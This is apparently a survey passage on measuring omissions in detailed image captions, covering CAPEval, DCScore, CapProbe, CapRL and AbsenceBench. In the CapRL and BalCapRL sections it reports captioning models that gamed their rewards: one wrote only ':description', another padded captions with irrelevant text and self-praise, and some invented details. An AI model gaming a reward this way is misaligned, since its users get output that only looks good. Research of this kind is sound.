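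| Dataset | Images | Average length | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 7,805 | 1,111 words, including regions | Qualification test for workers |
| DOCCI | 14,847 | 136 words | Notes on key details before drafting |
| ImageInWords | 9,018 | 217 tokens (words or parts of words) | Other annotators revise the text |
| PixMo-Cap | 712,000 | 196 words | Voice recordings |

Length alone is a poor measure of completeness. Garg and colleagues found that joining all of DCI's text for an image often produces repeated or heavily overlapping sentences.

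### What careful annotators leave out

Garg and colleagues tested how complete the DCI and DOCCI descriptions were. Their annotators wrote new descriptions for 112 DCI images and 100 DOCCI images. Raters then compared the old and new texts side by side and judged, among other things, which better covered the key information and objects in the image.

| More comprehensive text | DCI images | DOCCI images |
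|---|---|---|
| New description | 71% | 52% |
| Neither | 19% | 38% |
| Original description | 10% | 10% |

The original descriptions therefore often lacked something that raters considered important. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DCI because it used only DCI's whole-image text, not its region descriptions. Raters also found that the new descriptions described the key objects more specifically in 88% of the comparisons with DCI and 87% of those with DOCCI. This suggests that the earlier annotators more often described an object in too little detail than left it out.

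The new descriptions have gaps too, since the original description was more comprehensive for one image in ten. Raters comparing two texts will also miss a detail that both leave out, unless they look for it in the image.

Model-written captions sometimes include details that human descriptions leave out. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo of a yacht in front of a large building, where GPT-4o's caption mentions a poster in one of the windows that the DOCCI description omits. In DCI, some gaps come from the procedure. Urbanek and colleagues removed very small regions and say that the remaining ones don't cover everything a person could recognise in the image.

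### Molmo's caption F1

One way to fill the gaps is to combine several people's descriptions. Deitke and colleagues did this to evaluate Molmo, the family of vision-language models they trained on PixMo-Cap. They collected up to six spoken descriptions for each of 1,500 new images, and GPT-4o scores a caption against them as follows:

1. It lists the atomic facts in the caption and, separately, those in the transcripts.
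2. It matches the two lists. Recall is the share of transcript facts that the caption contains.
3. It checks each fact in the caption against the full transcripts. Precision is the share that is consistent with them.

The program averages precision and recall over all images and combines the two averages into an F1 score. As in the Pyramid method, one person's omission matters less when others mention the same thing, but unlike that method, the program gives a detail the same weight whether one speaker mentioned it or all six did.

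GPT-4o scores captions without using the image. If none of the speakers mentioned the quicksand sign, a caption gains no recall by including it. The effect on precision depends on whether GPT-4o treats unmentioned details as consistent with what the speakers said.

Molmo's training also allowed a direct test of length, because most training prompts included a number for the caption's rough length. Given a low number, the trained model wrote short captions that had lower recall but could be more accurate, because they described only the conspicuous parts of the image. Deitke and colleagues compared versions of their model at a single setting, equivalent to about 975 characters, so that no version could raise its score much just by writing more. DUC's fixed summary length had the same effect.

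They based most of their decisions about model design and captioning data on this score. Their evidence that the score is valid is their informal impression that captions got better when it rose. Higher scores usually went with better results on other tasks. One exception was a version trained on GPT-4o's captions, which had a lower caption F1 than the version trained on human descriptions (52.9 against 54.1) but a higher average on 11 other benchmarks (77.5 against 76.9).

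### CAPEval: a checklist for each image

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, August 2026) introduced a newer benchmark with only 300 images but very detailed answer keys. One annotator describes everything visible in an image, including all legible text, and a second reviews the description for accuracy and completeness. Annotators then split it into a checklist averaging about 50 items. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, compares the caption with the checklist, without the image, and marks each item as correctly described, wrongly described or not mentioned.

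CAPEval calls its first score Coverage, but it is really a mention rate, because wrong descriptions count as well as right ones:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}{\text{all items}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{right} + \text{wrong}}$$

A caption that calls a red car blue therefore counts as covering the car's colour. Multiplying the two scores gives the share of items that the caption describes correctly, which is closer to recall as other benchmarks define it. The last column below shows this product, which is approximate if the published scores are averages over images.

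| Model | Mention rate | Precision | Described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.2% | 82.5% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 79.0% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 68.5% | 86.1% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 46.5% | 72.6% | 34% |
| InternVL3.5 1B | 48.3% | 65.2% | 31% |

Even the best of the 14 models left out about a fifth of the items. The smallest InternVL model mentioned slightly more than the 8B model but got less of it right.

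CAPEval's formula for precision also covers only the checklist, although Liu and colleagues describe precision as the share of all the caption's claims that are correct. If a caption invents a lighthouse and no checklist item concerns lighthouses, the score doesn't change.

The items also overlap. For Liu and colleagues' example image of an amusement park, nine of the 56 items concern one person standing near a pool. Two cover the person's black coat, two a pink headscarf and two the fact that the person is facing away from the camera. A caption that leaves this person out misses 16% of the checklist, while each of the park's attractions accounts for far fewer items. The repeated items act as importance weights that nobody seems to have chosen.

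Liu and colleagues also tested whether omissions matter when captions serve as training data. They had ten models caption the same images, then used the captions in otherwise identical training runs. Of the two scores, only the mention rate was a statistically significant predictor of later performance for vision-language models, and only precision was for image generators. This is useful evidence that the relative harm of omissions and errors can depend on what the captions are used for. However, the two scores mostly rise together, and ten captioning models are few for separating their effects.

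### How DCScore works

DeCapBench's metric, DCScore, differs from both of these because it checks captions against the image as well as the reference. The references are 400 ImageInWords descriptions, which human experts have split into atomic facts. Ye and colleagues call these facts primitive information units. GPT-4o then does the rest:

1. **Splitting.** It splits the caption into units, sentence by sentence, and marks whether each one directly describes the image or is an inference, such as a remark about the mood.
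2. **Matching.** It looks for a corresponding unit in the reference.
3. **Checking.** It looks at the image and the reference and decides whether each unit in the caption is correct.

Let N be the number of units in the caption and T the number that are correct. Let M be the number of units in the reference, m the number of matches, and u the number of correct units in the caption that match nothing in the reference. Then

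$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{m + u}{M + u}$$

Suppose the reference has 20 units and the caption has 15. Ten of the caption's units are correct and match the reference, three are correct but missing from the reference, and two are false. Precision is 13/15, or 0.87. Recall is (10 + 3)/(20 + 3), or 0.57, compared with 10/20, or 0.50, under the usual formula.

The program calculates one F1 score from all the units and another from only the units that directly describe the image. The final score is the average of the two, on a scale from 0 to 100.

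The term u compensates for omissions in the reference. If the annotator overlooked the quicksand sign, a caption that mentions it gets credit in both precision and recall, whereas Molmo's caption F1 can't credit it in recall.

The instructions for the matching step allow GPT-4o to accept inexact matches, including those with errors in attributes or positions. A unit that gives the wrong colour for a car can apparently still match the reference. It would then raise recall, as in CAPEval, and the caption would lose points only in precision.

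### Agreement with human ratings

Ye and colleagues had annotators rate 500 captions from different models and compared the ratings with DCScore and 13 other metrics. The table shows the correlations for eight of these metrics.

| Metric | How it works | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DCScore | Checks units against reference and image | 0.66 |
| FLEUR | A vision-language model grades the caption | 0.42 |
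| CLAIR | A language model compares caption and reference | 0.38 |
| METEOR | Word overlap, allowing synonyms | 0.36 |
| BLEU-4 | Overlap of word sequences | 0.34 |
| ROUGE | Overlap of word sequences | 0.25 |
| CLIPScore | Estimated similarity of image and text | 0.22 |
| CIDEr | Overlap of word sequences with the references | 0.05 |

DCScore is clearly the best of these, but its correlation of 0.66 accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the remaining variation may be noise in the ratings. Cheng and colleagues tried scoring detailed captions from 1 to 5 and gave up because their annotators agreed too little. The published version of *Painting with Words* gives the number of raters as "X", apparently an unfilled placeholder, so it is hard to judge how reliable the average rating was.

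More detailed references raised the correlation. It was 0.55 with short references in the style of COCO, 0.61 with captions by InstructBLIP (a vision-language model from 2023), 0.65 with captions by GPT-4o, and 0.66 with the human descriptions. GPT-4o's captions were therefore almost as useful here as those from people. Even with short references, the correlation was higher than for any other metric, probably because the image check still catches false statements and gives credit for true ones that the reference lacks.

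That credit also brought DCScore closer to human judgement, raising the correlation from 0.62 to 0.66. This is indirect evidence that the human references omit details that raters value. But adding the credit worsened a second measure, based on how far the scores are from the ratings in absolute terms, from 0.72 to 1.54 (lower is better). This would be consistent with the credit making some scores too high.

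Agreement was better for ranking whole models, as it was with AutoNuggetizer. Across 13 vision-language models, DeCapBench's ranking correlated at 0.90 with a ranking based on more than 1,000 votes between pairs of captions.

### How true but trivial statements raise recall

The credit for extra units has a serious weakness, as a calculation of our own shows. Suppose a reference has 20 units and a caption matches ten of them. Its recall is 0.50. The program then adds 60 statements that are true but trivial: the sand is below the sky, the man has two arms, the dog has a tail. None of them appears in the reference. Recall becomes

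$$\frac{10 + 60}{20 + 60} = 0.875$$

although the caption still lacks the same ten units.

| True units added | Reference units missing | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| 180 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

A concise caption that includes 17 of the 20 reference units and nothing else has a recall of 0.85, so it scores lower than the padded caption, which includes only ten. The padding doesn't lower precision, which stays at 1.00 because every added statement is true.

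The formula counts each new true unit as if it had been in the reference and the caption had found it. This is reasonable for a warning sign that the annotator overlooked, but the formula counts the dog's tail the same way, and the share of missing units shrinks from 10/20 to 10/80 as the caption grows.

Ordinary recall doesn't have this problem, since statements outside the answer key don't affect it, but for the same reason it gives no credit for the sign. A compromise would be to credit only the extra units that a judge considers important, as the relevance filters for long answers do. The metric would then depend on how well the judge assesses importance, as well as how accurately it reads the image. A later section discusses general defences against padding.

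### Rewarding detail and correctness

Ye and colleagues also used units to train captioning models, with a method they call FeedQuill. A model writes several captions for the same image. A language model splits them into units, and other vision-language models check whether each unit is correct. This produces two sets of preferences between captions, one favoring a larger share of correct units and the other favoring more units, whether or not they are correct.

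A separate reward model learned from each set to predict which caption is preferable. Reinforcement learning then trained the captioning model to write captions that score well. In the combined version, the reward for the number of units had half the weight of the reward for correctness.

The main comparison used two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. LLaVA-W is another benchmark, in which a GPT model grades answers to questions about images.

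| Reward | 7B: DeCapBench | 7B: LLaVA-W | 13B: DeCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.50 | 65.3 | 25.55 |
| Number of units only | 10.03 | 46.2 | 15.11 |
| Correctness only | 25.21 | 67.3 | 26.23 |
| Both | 34.52 | 76.0 | 37.73 |

When the smaller model was rewarded only for the number of units, its DeCapBench score fell by more than half. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a constraint on precision, since a model can increase the number by making things up. Rewarding only correctness hardly helped, probably because a model can get a high reward by making a few safe statements.

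The two rewards work better together than their separate effects would suggest. The reward for correctness alone added 0.71 points and the reward for the number of statements alone took away 14.47, but the combination added 10.02. With both, making false statements and saying little each lower the model's reward, so the surest way to raise it is to add correct statements. The same pattern appeared in the larger model and on LLaVA-W, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance or specific to DeCapBench.

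The experiment doesn't show that the additional statements were worth making. Neither reward measures importance, and DCScore gives credit for any true unit, so a model that learned to add trivial details could also have improved its score. The gain on LLaVA-W suggests that at least some of the added detail was useful, but the similar pair of rewards described in the first section led a model to add irrelevant detail.

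The similarity between the reward and the metric also makes it harder to compare FeedQuill-trained models with others. When Ye and colleagues applied FeedQuill to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a stronger model from 2024, its DeCapBench score rose from 43.49 to 55.65, above GPT-4o's 53.44. On WildVision, which simulates people's preferences between answers to real-world questions about images, the trained model scored 59.60 and GPT-4o scored 89.41. These results don't contradict each other, because WildVision tests much more than captioning. But a model rewarded for the number and correctness of its units has an advantage on a benchmark that measures much the same thing.

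### Do caption metrics just reward length?

CapArena tests caption metrics against human judgement on a larger scale. Annotators saw two captions for a DOCCI image and chose the better one or called a tie, rather than rating single captions. Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 judgements between October 2024 and February 2025, covering 14 models and the human descriptions. GPT-4o's captions did at least as well as the human ones.

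Annotators were instructed to consider whether the caption was accurate and included the important content, and to penalize invented objects strictly. They were also told that longer captions weren't inherently better and that if two captions were equally informative, the shorter one was at least as good.

The table below shows how often several metrics gave the same verdict as the annotators, counting a tie as a third verdict. It also shows how closely each metric's ranking of the models matched the ranking from human votes. Cheng and colleagues included a rule that picks the longer caption.

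| Method | Same verdict on a pair | Correlation of model rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Another human annotator | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o judge, with human description | 62.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o judge, image only | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |

On single pairs, the length rule matched human judgments more often than any of the ten captioning metrics. Only vision-language models acting as judges did better. A metric can therefore look fairly good on detailed captions while measuring little more than their length.

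The annotators may have preferred longer captions because these can cover more of the image, which they were supposed to value. They may also have been swayed by length itself, despite their instructions. The votes alone aren't enough to tell whether one or both of these explanations is right.

Length did much worse at ranking models because it consistently overrates wordy ones, so its errors don't cancel out. METEOR also consistently favours some models. Its estimates of how often each model wins were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o as a judge. METEOR and length favour different models, so length can't explain all of their biases.

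Longer captions don't always score higher. In an automated version of the benchmark judged by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote captions about two and a half times as long as Qwen2.5-VL 72B's but scored slightly lower.

VDC-Score is the closest of these metrics to a recall measure. It turns the human description into questions with known answers, then uses a language model to check whether the caption gives those answers, an approach related to CapProbe's. It ranked models well but was much less reliable on single pairs of captions. When the two models were of similar quality, it agreed with people on 46.0% of pairs, compared with 52.1% for the length rule, 55.7% for GPT-4o and 62.0% for a second annotator.

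CapArena's comparison doesn't include DCScore, and Ye and colleagues didn't compare DCScore with caption length, so it is unknown how close a word count would come to DCScore's correlation of 0.66.

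## CapProbe: answering questions from the caption alone

Another way to find out what a caption omits is to use it in place of the image. A language model that can't see the image reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the scene, such as what the sign on the beach warns of. If the caption doesn't mention the sign, the model can reply that the caption doesn't give the answer. The questions determine which details the caption is checked for, and each unanswered question points to a possible omission.

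*VQA* (2015), a dataset of questions about images, used this idea before current models existed. People who tried to answer the questions from a human-written caption did better than people who had only the question, but significantly worse than people who could see the image.

### CaptionQA

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a benchmark with 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images are everyday photos, documents, shopping pages and scenes that a robot might encounter. For each kind of image, a model drafted a list of the information that practical uses require, experts revised the list, and language models wrote questions about its items. A text-only model then tried each question ten times without a caption. Questions that it answered correctly too often were dropped, since they don't test the caption.

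The reading model, Qwen2.5 72B, gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it chooses "Cannot answer from the caption", it gets 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of other options. With four other options, that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that a random guess would earn on average. Leaving a detail out therefore scores higher than misleading the reader, but an empty caption would also score around 30%.

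A model can answer a question about an image correctly and still leave the answer out of its caption. GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, but accuracy fell by about 9 points when the answers had to come from its captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision 7B, a small open model, were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the answers had to come from their captions.

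Longer captions helped only up to a point. Increasing the average length from 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 points, but increasing it from 317 to 471 added just 0.35. When models were given the list of topics to cover, they scored 10.8 points lower on average than when they were asked for a very long caption. They tended to copy the list's format and fill in little.

### Questions about each part of an image

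In August 2026, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, introduced a benchmark with fewer images but more questions about each. It has 346 images and 25,650 questions, an average of 74 per image, and ties every question to a particular region of the image. The researchers built it in five steps:

1. They selected images from three public collections to cover 37 broad subjects, from food to religion.
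2. One program outlined objects and another added background areas such as sky and walls. This gave 5.4 regions per image on average.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro described each region in a fixed format that covers its position, appearance, any text, and what is happening there.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 used these descriptions and the image to write as many four-option questions as they could. A program removed near-duplicates, which cut the total from 50,902 to 39,127, and the researchers then dropped some images to balance the subjects.
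5. Three annotators checked the remaining 26,062 questions against the images and deleted 1.6% of them. An expert reviewed every edited question and 5% of those accepted unchanged.

The annotators spent about 200 hours on this, or a little under half a minute per question. Only one annotator checked each question, so there is no figure for agreement between annotators. Huang and colleagues also don't report how many questions the annotators corrected. In samples from CaptionQA, 12% to 14% of questions were faulty before the final checks.

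Nor do they report how many important objects the two programs failed to outline, and there may be no questions about those.

### Separating unanswered from wrong

The reading model, Qwen3-32B, sees one question at a time with the caption and a fifth option, "Not mentioned / Cannot be determined". Let M be the number of questions, U the number for which it chooses this fifth option, and C the number it answers correctly. Then

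$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{M-U}{M}, \qquad \text{Effective Accuracy} = \frac{C}{M-U}$$

$$\text{Overall Accuracy} = \frac{C}{M} = \text{Coverage} \times \text{Effective Accuracy}$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Coverage is 0.7368 and Effective Accuracy is 0.9327, which gives an Overall Accuracy of 0.6872. Out of 100 questions, the reading model answers about 69 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines to answer 26.

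Overall Accuracy is the closest of the three to recall. Coverage also counts wrong answers, like CAPEval's mention rate.

| Captioning model | Coverage | Effective Accuracy | Overall Accuracy | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% | 561 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% | 433 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 66.3% | 93.3% | 61.9% | 409 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.9% | 93.3% | 55.9% | 303 |
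| Qwen3-VL 8B | 59.4% | 92.7% | 55.1% | 409 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% | 349 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 222 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% | 173 |

All 13 models tested had an Effective Accuracy between 92.7% and 94.5%, but their Coverage ranged from 36.4% to 73.7%. On these questions, the models therefore differed mainly in what they left out. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, had the lowest Coverage but the highest Effective Accuracy, so it would have ranked first if only committed answers were scored.

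The captions may have differed in truthfulness even though Effective Accuracy was nearly constant. The questions don't cover objects that a caption invents. A wrong detail may also match none of the options. If a caption calls a red car green and green isn't offered, the reading model may decline to answer, so the error looks like an omission. Mistakes in the questions or by the reading model would affect every caption, which could also make the captioning models look more alike. Huang and colleagues call the split a proxy that depends on the reading model.

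One CapProbe example shows a young man on a stage with a microphone and a skateboard. The question is how the camera frames him, and the correct option is from the head to mid-thigh. GPT-5.5's caption doesn't mention the framing, so the reading model should decline to answer. Gemini's caption describes him as shown from the waist up, which matches no option exactly, so the reading model has to decide whether that is close enough.

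### Caption length and density

All 13 models received the same prompt, to describe the image in detail, with no set length. Across the models' published averages, caption length and Coverage had a correlation of 0.88. But Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3.5 397B both averaged 409 tokens, and the larger model's Coverage was 7 points higher.

To take length into account, Huang and colleagues calculate a density score. For an image with M questions, C correct answers and a caption of T tokens, it is

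$$d = \frac{C/M}{T} \times 1000$$

Averaged over images, GPT-5.5 scores 2.53 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 1.34. By this measure GPT-5.5 is almost twice as efficient, although the reading model answers 21 fewer of every 100 questions correctly from its captions.

Density mostly favors short captions. The first sentence of a caption usually covers the main subject and answers several questions, while later sentences add smaller details. Density therefore tends to fall as a caption grows, even if every sentence is useful. Suppose a caption says only that a young man stands on a dark stage with a microphone and a skateboard. If it has 15 tokens and answers 5 of 74 questions, its density is 4.5, well above that of any model tested. GPT-4o has the highest average density of the 13 models, at 2.55, and the lowest Coverage.

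Density is more informative when two captions have similar Coverage. For example, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL 8B are within a point of each other on Coverage, but Kimi's captions are about a quarter shorter. Comparing Coverage at a fixed length, as the Molmo paper did with recall, would measure efficiency more directly.

### How reliable the scores are

The choice of reading model changes the scores enormously. Huang and colleagues had two other models read the captions from the top three captioning models:

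| Captioning model | Read by Qwen3-32B | Read by Qwen3-8B | Read by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1% | 38.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 61.9% | 38.1% | 73.1% |

Overall Accuracy for the same Gemini captions varies by 35 points depending on the reader, about as much as the gap between the best and worst captioning models with the standard reader. Huang and colleagues think the main reason is that some readers guess where others decline to answer. The three models stay in the same order, so the benchmark seems usable for comparisons with a fixed reader, though three models is a small sample. The scores can't establish what share of an image's content a caption leaves out. Huang and colleagues also don't compare the results with human readers or human ratings of the captions.

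Some questions may give away their own answers. One asks about the role of the young man "holding a microphone and a skateboard" and offers these choices: security guard, performer or speaker, audience member, and stagehand. A reader could probably choose correctly without a caption. CaptionQA filters out such questions, but CapProbe's procedure has no equivalent step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but as with GAMUT, it may have had an advantage, because it wrote all the region descriptions and some of the questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a test with other question writers to future work. GPT-5.5 also wrote some of the questions and came second to last, so writing questions wasn't enough for a high score. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat GPT-5.5 on CAPEval, where people wrote the checklists, but by only 7 points in mention rate, compared with 23 points in Coverage here. Gemini's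 lead is therefore probably real, but CapProbe may exaggerate it.

Every question also has equal weight. Another question about the young man is what shape the microphone's head is, and the answer is spherical. None of the three published captions mentions this, and few readers would notice the omission. Because the question writers had to produce as many questions as possible, such details can make up a large part of the score. A low Coverage score may therefore be partly due to a sensible choice of what to mention.

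Overall Accuracy gives no credit for a wrong answer or an unanswered question, so guessing at uncertain details can't lower a captioning model's score. The guesses would show up in Effective Accuracy, but only if a question covers those details.

### Training models to answer the questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of test as a training reward. Its captioning model, based on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, writes several captions for each image. A text-only model then answers questions from each caption, and training makes the captioning model more likely to write captions that lead to correct answers. The captioning model never sees the questions, so it has to cover anything that might be asked. This may be why one question per image worked almost as well as three, with an improvement of 7.4 points compared with 7.9.

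Training raised the model's average from 39.9 to 48.3 on a separate set of benchmarks in which a text-only model answers questions from captions. A model with 72 billion parameters had the same average. These benchmarks closely resemble the reward and even use a similar model to read the captions, so the results from using the captions as training data are stronger evidence. When Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in two existing datasets with CapRL's and kept the images, models trained on them scored an average of 2.0 and 2.8 points higher across 12 benchmarks.

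They also tried having a model grade the captions directly, using two different judges. One scored short captions higher, and the captioning model ended up writing only ":description". The other scored long captions higher, and the captioning model padded its captions with irrelevant text, including claims about their own quality.

CapRL's reward has weaknesses too. It has no "not mentioned" option, so the reading model must guess when the caption doesn't contain the answer. With four options, the guess is right about a quarter of the time. The captioning model therefore earns more reward on average by stating any detail to which it assigns more than a 25% probability of being true.

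Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, compared CapRL's model with the one it started from:

| Measure | Before training | After CapRL |
|---|---|---|
| CaptionQA | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| DCScore | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| CapArena preference score | −34.0 | −50.6 |
| Average caption length | 131 | 403 |

Captions became three times as long and answered more questions, but did worse in head-to-head comparisons with other models' captions. The head-to-head result depends on the judge. In *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran CapArena with Qwen3-VL 32B as the judge, CapRL's model scored 17.6 and the original scored −6.9.

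An experiment in *BalCapRL* shows more directly that the questions fail to measure writing quality. The paper's training method rewards correct statements, recall and good writing. Without the reward for writing, the CaptionQA score rose from 75.0 to 76.3, while average length grew from 203 to 375 and the preference score fell from −12.0 to −51.0. The text-only reader can evidently answer questions well from captions that the preference judge rates poorly.

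The evidence on errors is mixed. Tang and colleagues found that late in training the reward kept rising while the captions became markedly less accurate. They attributed this to the model inventing details that no question covers, and added a separate reward for correctness. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CapRL, reports no such decline for images. A measure of coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7, and factual accuracy rose from 79.3 to 80.5. For videos, however, precision fell on all three tests. On a test of objects, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8% while precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang, Xing and colleagues attribute the drop in precision partly to mistakes and partly to true details missing from the reference descriptions.

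They also had to add a penalty for length, because without it captions kept growing until more than 30% of them hit the limit and were cut off. Rewarding correctness can instead make captions too short. When Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed the length limits from their method, average caption length fell to 81, compared with 131 for the original model. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method that rewards captions for differences checked against the image, lists such "conservative under-captioning" among the failures it is designed to avoid.

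## AbsenceBench: can models find deleted lines?

Many of the methods so far depend on a language model noticing that something is missing. This is especially true of Dejl and colleagues' single prompt, which gives the model no list of expected content to check. A model that overlooks gaps would give incomplete texts high scores. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest setting possible to test whether models can find gaps.

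### The test

The model receives an original document and a copy from which a program has deleted about 10% of the lines. It has to list exactly the lines that are missing. The benchmark has 4,302 such pairs, of three kinds:

| Material | Source | Example of a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | Project Gutenberg, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines | The copy lacks the line "To me, I give these weedy rhymes" |
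| Number sequences | Generated by a program, in ascending, descending or random order | 117, 121, 125, 129 becomes 117, 125, 129 |
| Code changes | Pull requests (proposed changes) from 20 busy GitHub projects | A list of characters to replace loses its entry for "<" |

The prompts give each task a practical purpose. For poems, the model helps a student who recited a poem from memory and may have skipped lines. For code, it helps a developer check that a merge kept every change. The two documents together average about 5,000 tokens, which is short for current models.

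A missing line counts as found if the model's response contains it exactly. Fu and colleagues use F1 instead of recall because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole original. If ten lines are deleted from a 100-line poem, a response that lists all 100 has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Scoring needs no judge, and nobody has to decide which lines matter, because the program that deletes the lines also records them.

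### Results from 2025

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, including two that they ran both with and without extended reasoning. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for eight of these runs.

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
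| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

No model scored above 40.0 on code. GPT-4o's average score was 29 points below the best model's, but it beat that model by 8.5 points on code.

Reasoning helped modestly, adding 7.6 points to Gemini's average and 2.7 to Claude's, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 7.9%. It also used about 8,000 extra tokens per task, more than the two documents combined. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were rewriting the original in their reasoning to find the gaps.

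Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines between 0 and 50% and found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Their explanation is that heavy deletion often removes several lines in a row, which a model can copy out in one go, while scattered deletions force it to keep stopping and starting. Some of the effect may also come from the scoring formula. A model that copies out the whole original gets an F1 of 0.18 when 10% of the lines are missing and 0.67 when half are, so any model that lists too many lines will look better at high deletion rates. Low rates are more relevant to omission detection, since a text may lack only one important fact.

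### Inserted lines

Fu and colleagues also tested three models on the reverse task, in which a program added lines to the copy at the same rate and the model had to list the additions.

| Model | Poems: inserted | Poems: deleted | Code: inserted | Code: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

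On average, scores were 56.9 points lower for deletions than for insertions. However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and models were prompted to look for lines about Harry Potter. A model can find these lines in a poem or a code change without consulting the original. Inserting lines from another part of the same poem would have been a fairer comparison, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

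*AutoIndexer* (2026) provides some evidence of a real difference. It describes a model that learned to repair corrupted text by making edits. When drafts contained extra or wrong words, the model was about 90% accurate at telling corrupted text from clean text. When words were missing, it attempted a repair in only 43% of drafts. The model seems to have worked from the draft alone, so it may have had no way to detect some of the gaps.

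### The attention explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are hard to find because of how transformers work, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens and gives each one a query and a key, both of them lists of numbers. To process token i, it compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and calculates a weight for each:

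$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here q is a query, k is a key, d is the number of values in each, and a_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j. The model then combines information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. The model can attend directly to an inserted line, which has its own tokens and keys, but a deleted line leaves none at the gap in the copy to attend to.

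An obvious objection is that the deleted line is still in the input and has keys there, because the model also sees the original. If the two documents were swapped, the same line would count as an insertion. The line has no counterpart in the copy, so the model has to search for a match and recognise that there isn't one. That may well be awkward for attention, though nothing in the formula makes it impossible. The attention weights always add up to 1, so a search without a match still returns a blend of other lines.

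### The placeholder experiment

To test their explanation, Fu and colleagues marked each gap in the copy with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or ten underscores, which gave the model something to attend to there. The table shows average F1 over the three kinds of material.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
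| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

Scores rose by 35.7% on average. This is a relative gain, equal to about 16 points.

The experiment shows that models find deletions more easily when the gaps are marked. This is consistent with the attention explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the markers also make the task easier by showing where each gap is. The model then only has to look up the corresponding text in the original. The same markers would help a person compare two long poems, but that wouldn't show that people can't attend to gaps. Fu and colleagues did not examine the attention weights.

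The scores with markers also suggest another problem. GPT-4.1 mini reached only 52.1 with every gap labelled, so it must have had trouble finding the matching lines in the original or listing only those lines. In their discussion, Fu and colleagues call the lack of anything to attend to "at least one aspect" of the problem, which is a fair reading. In their abstract, they go further and call it a fundamental limitation of transformers.

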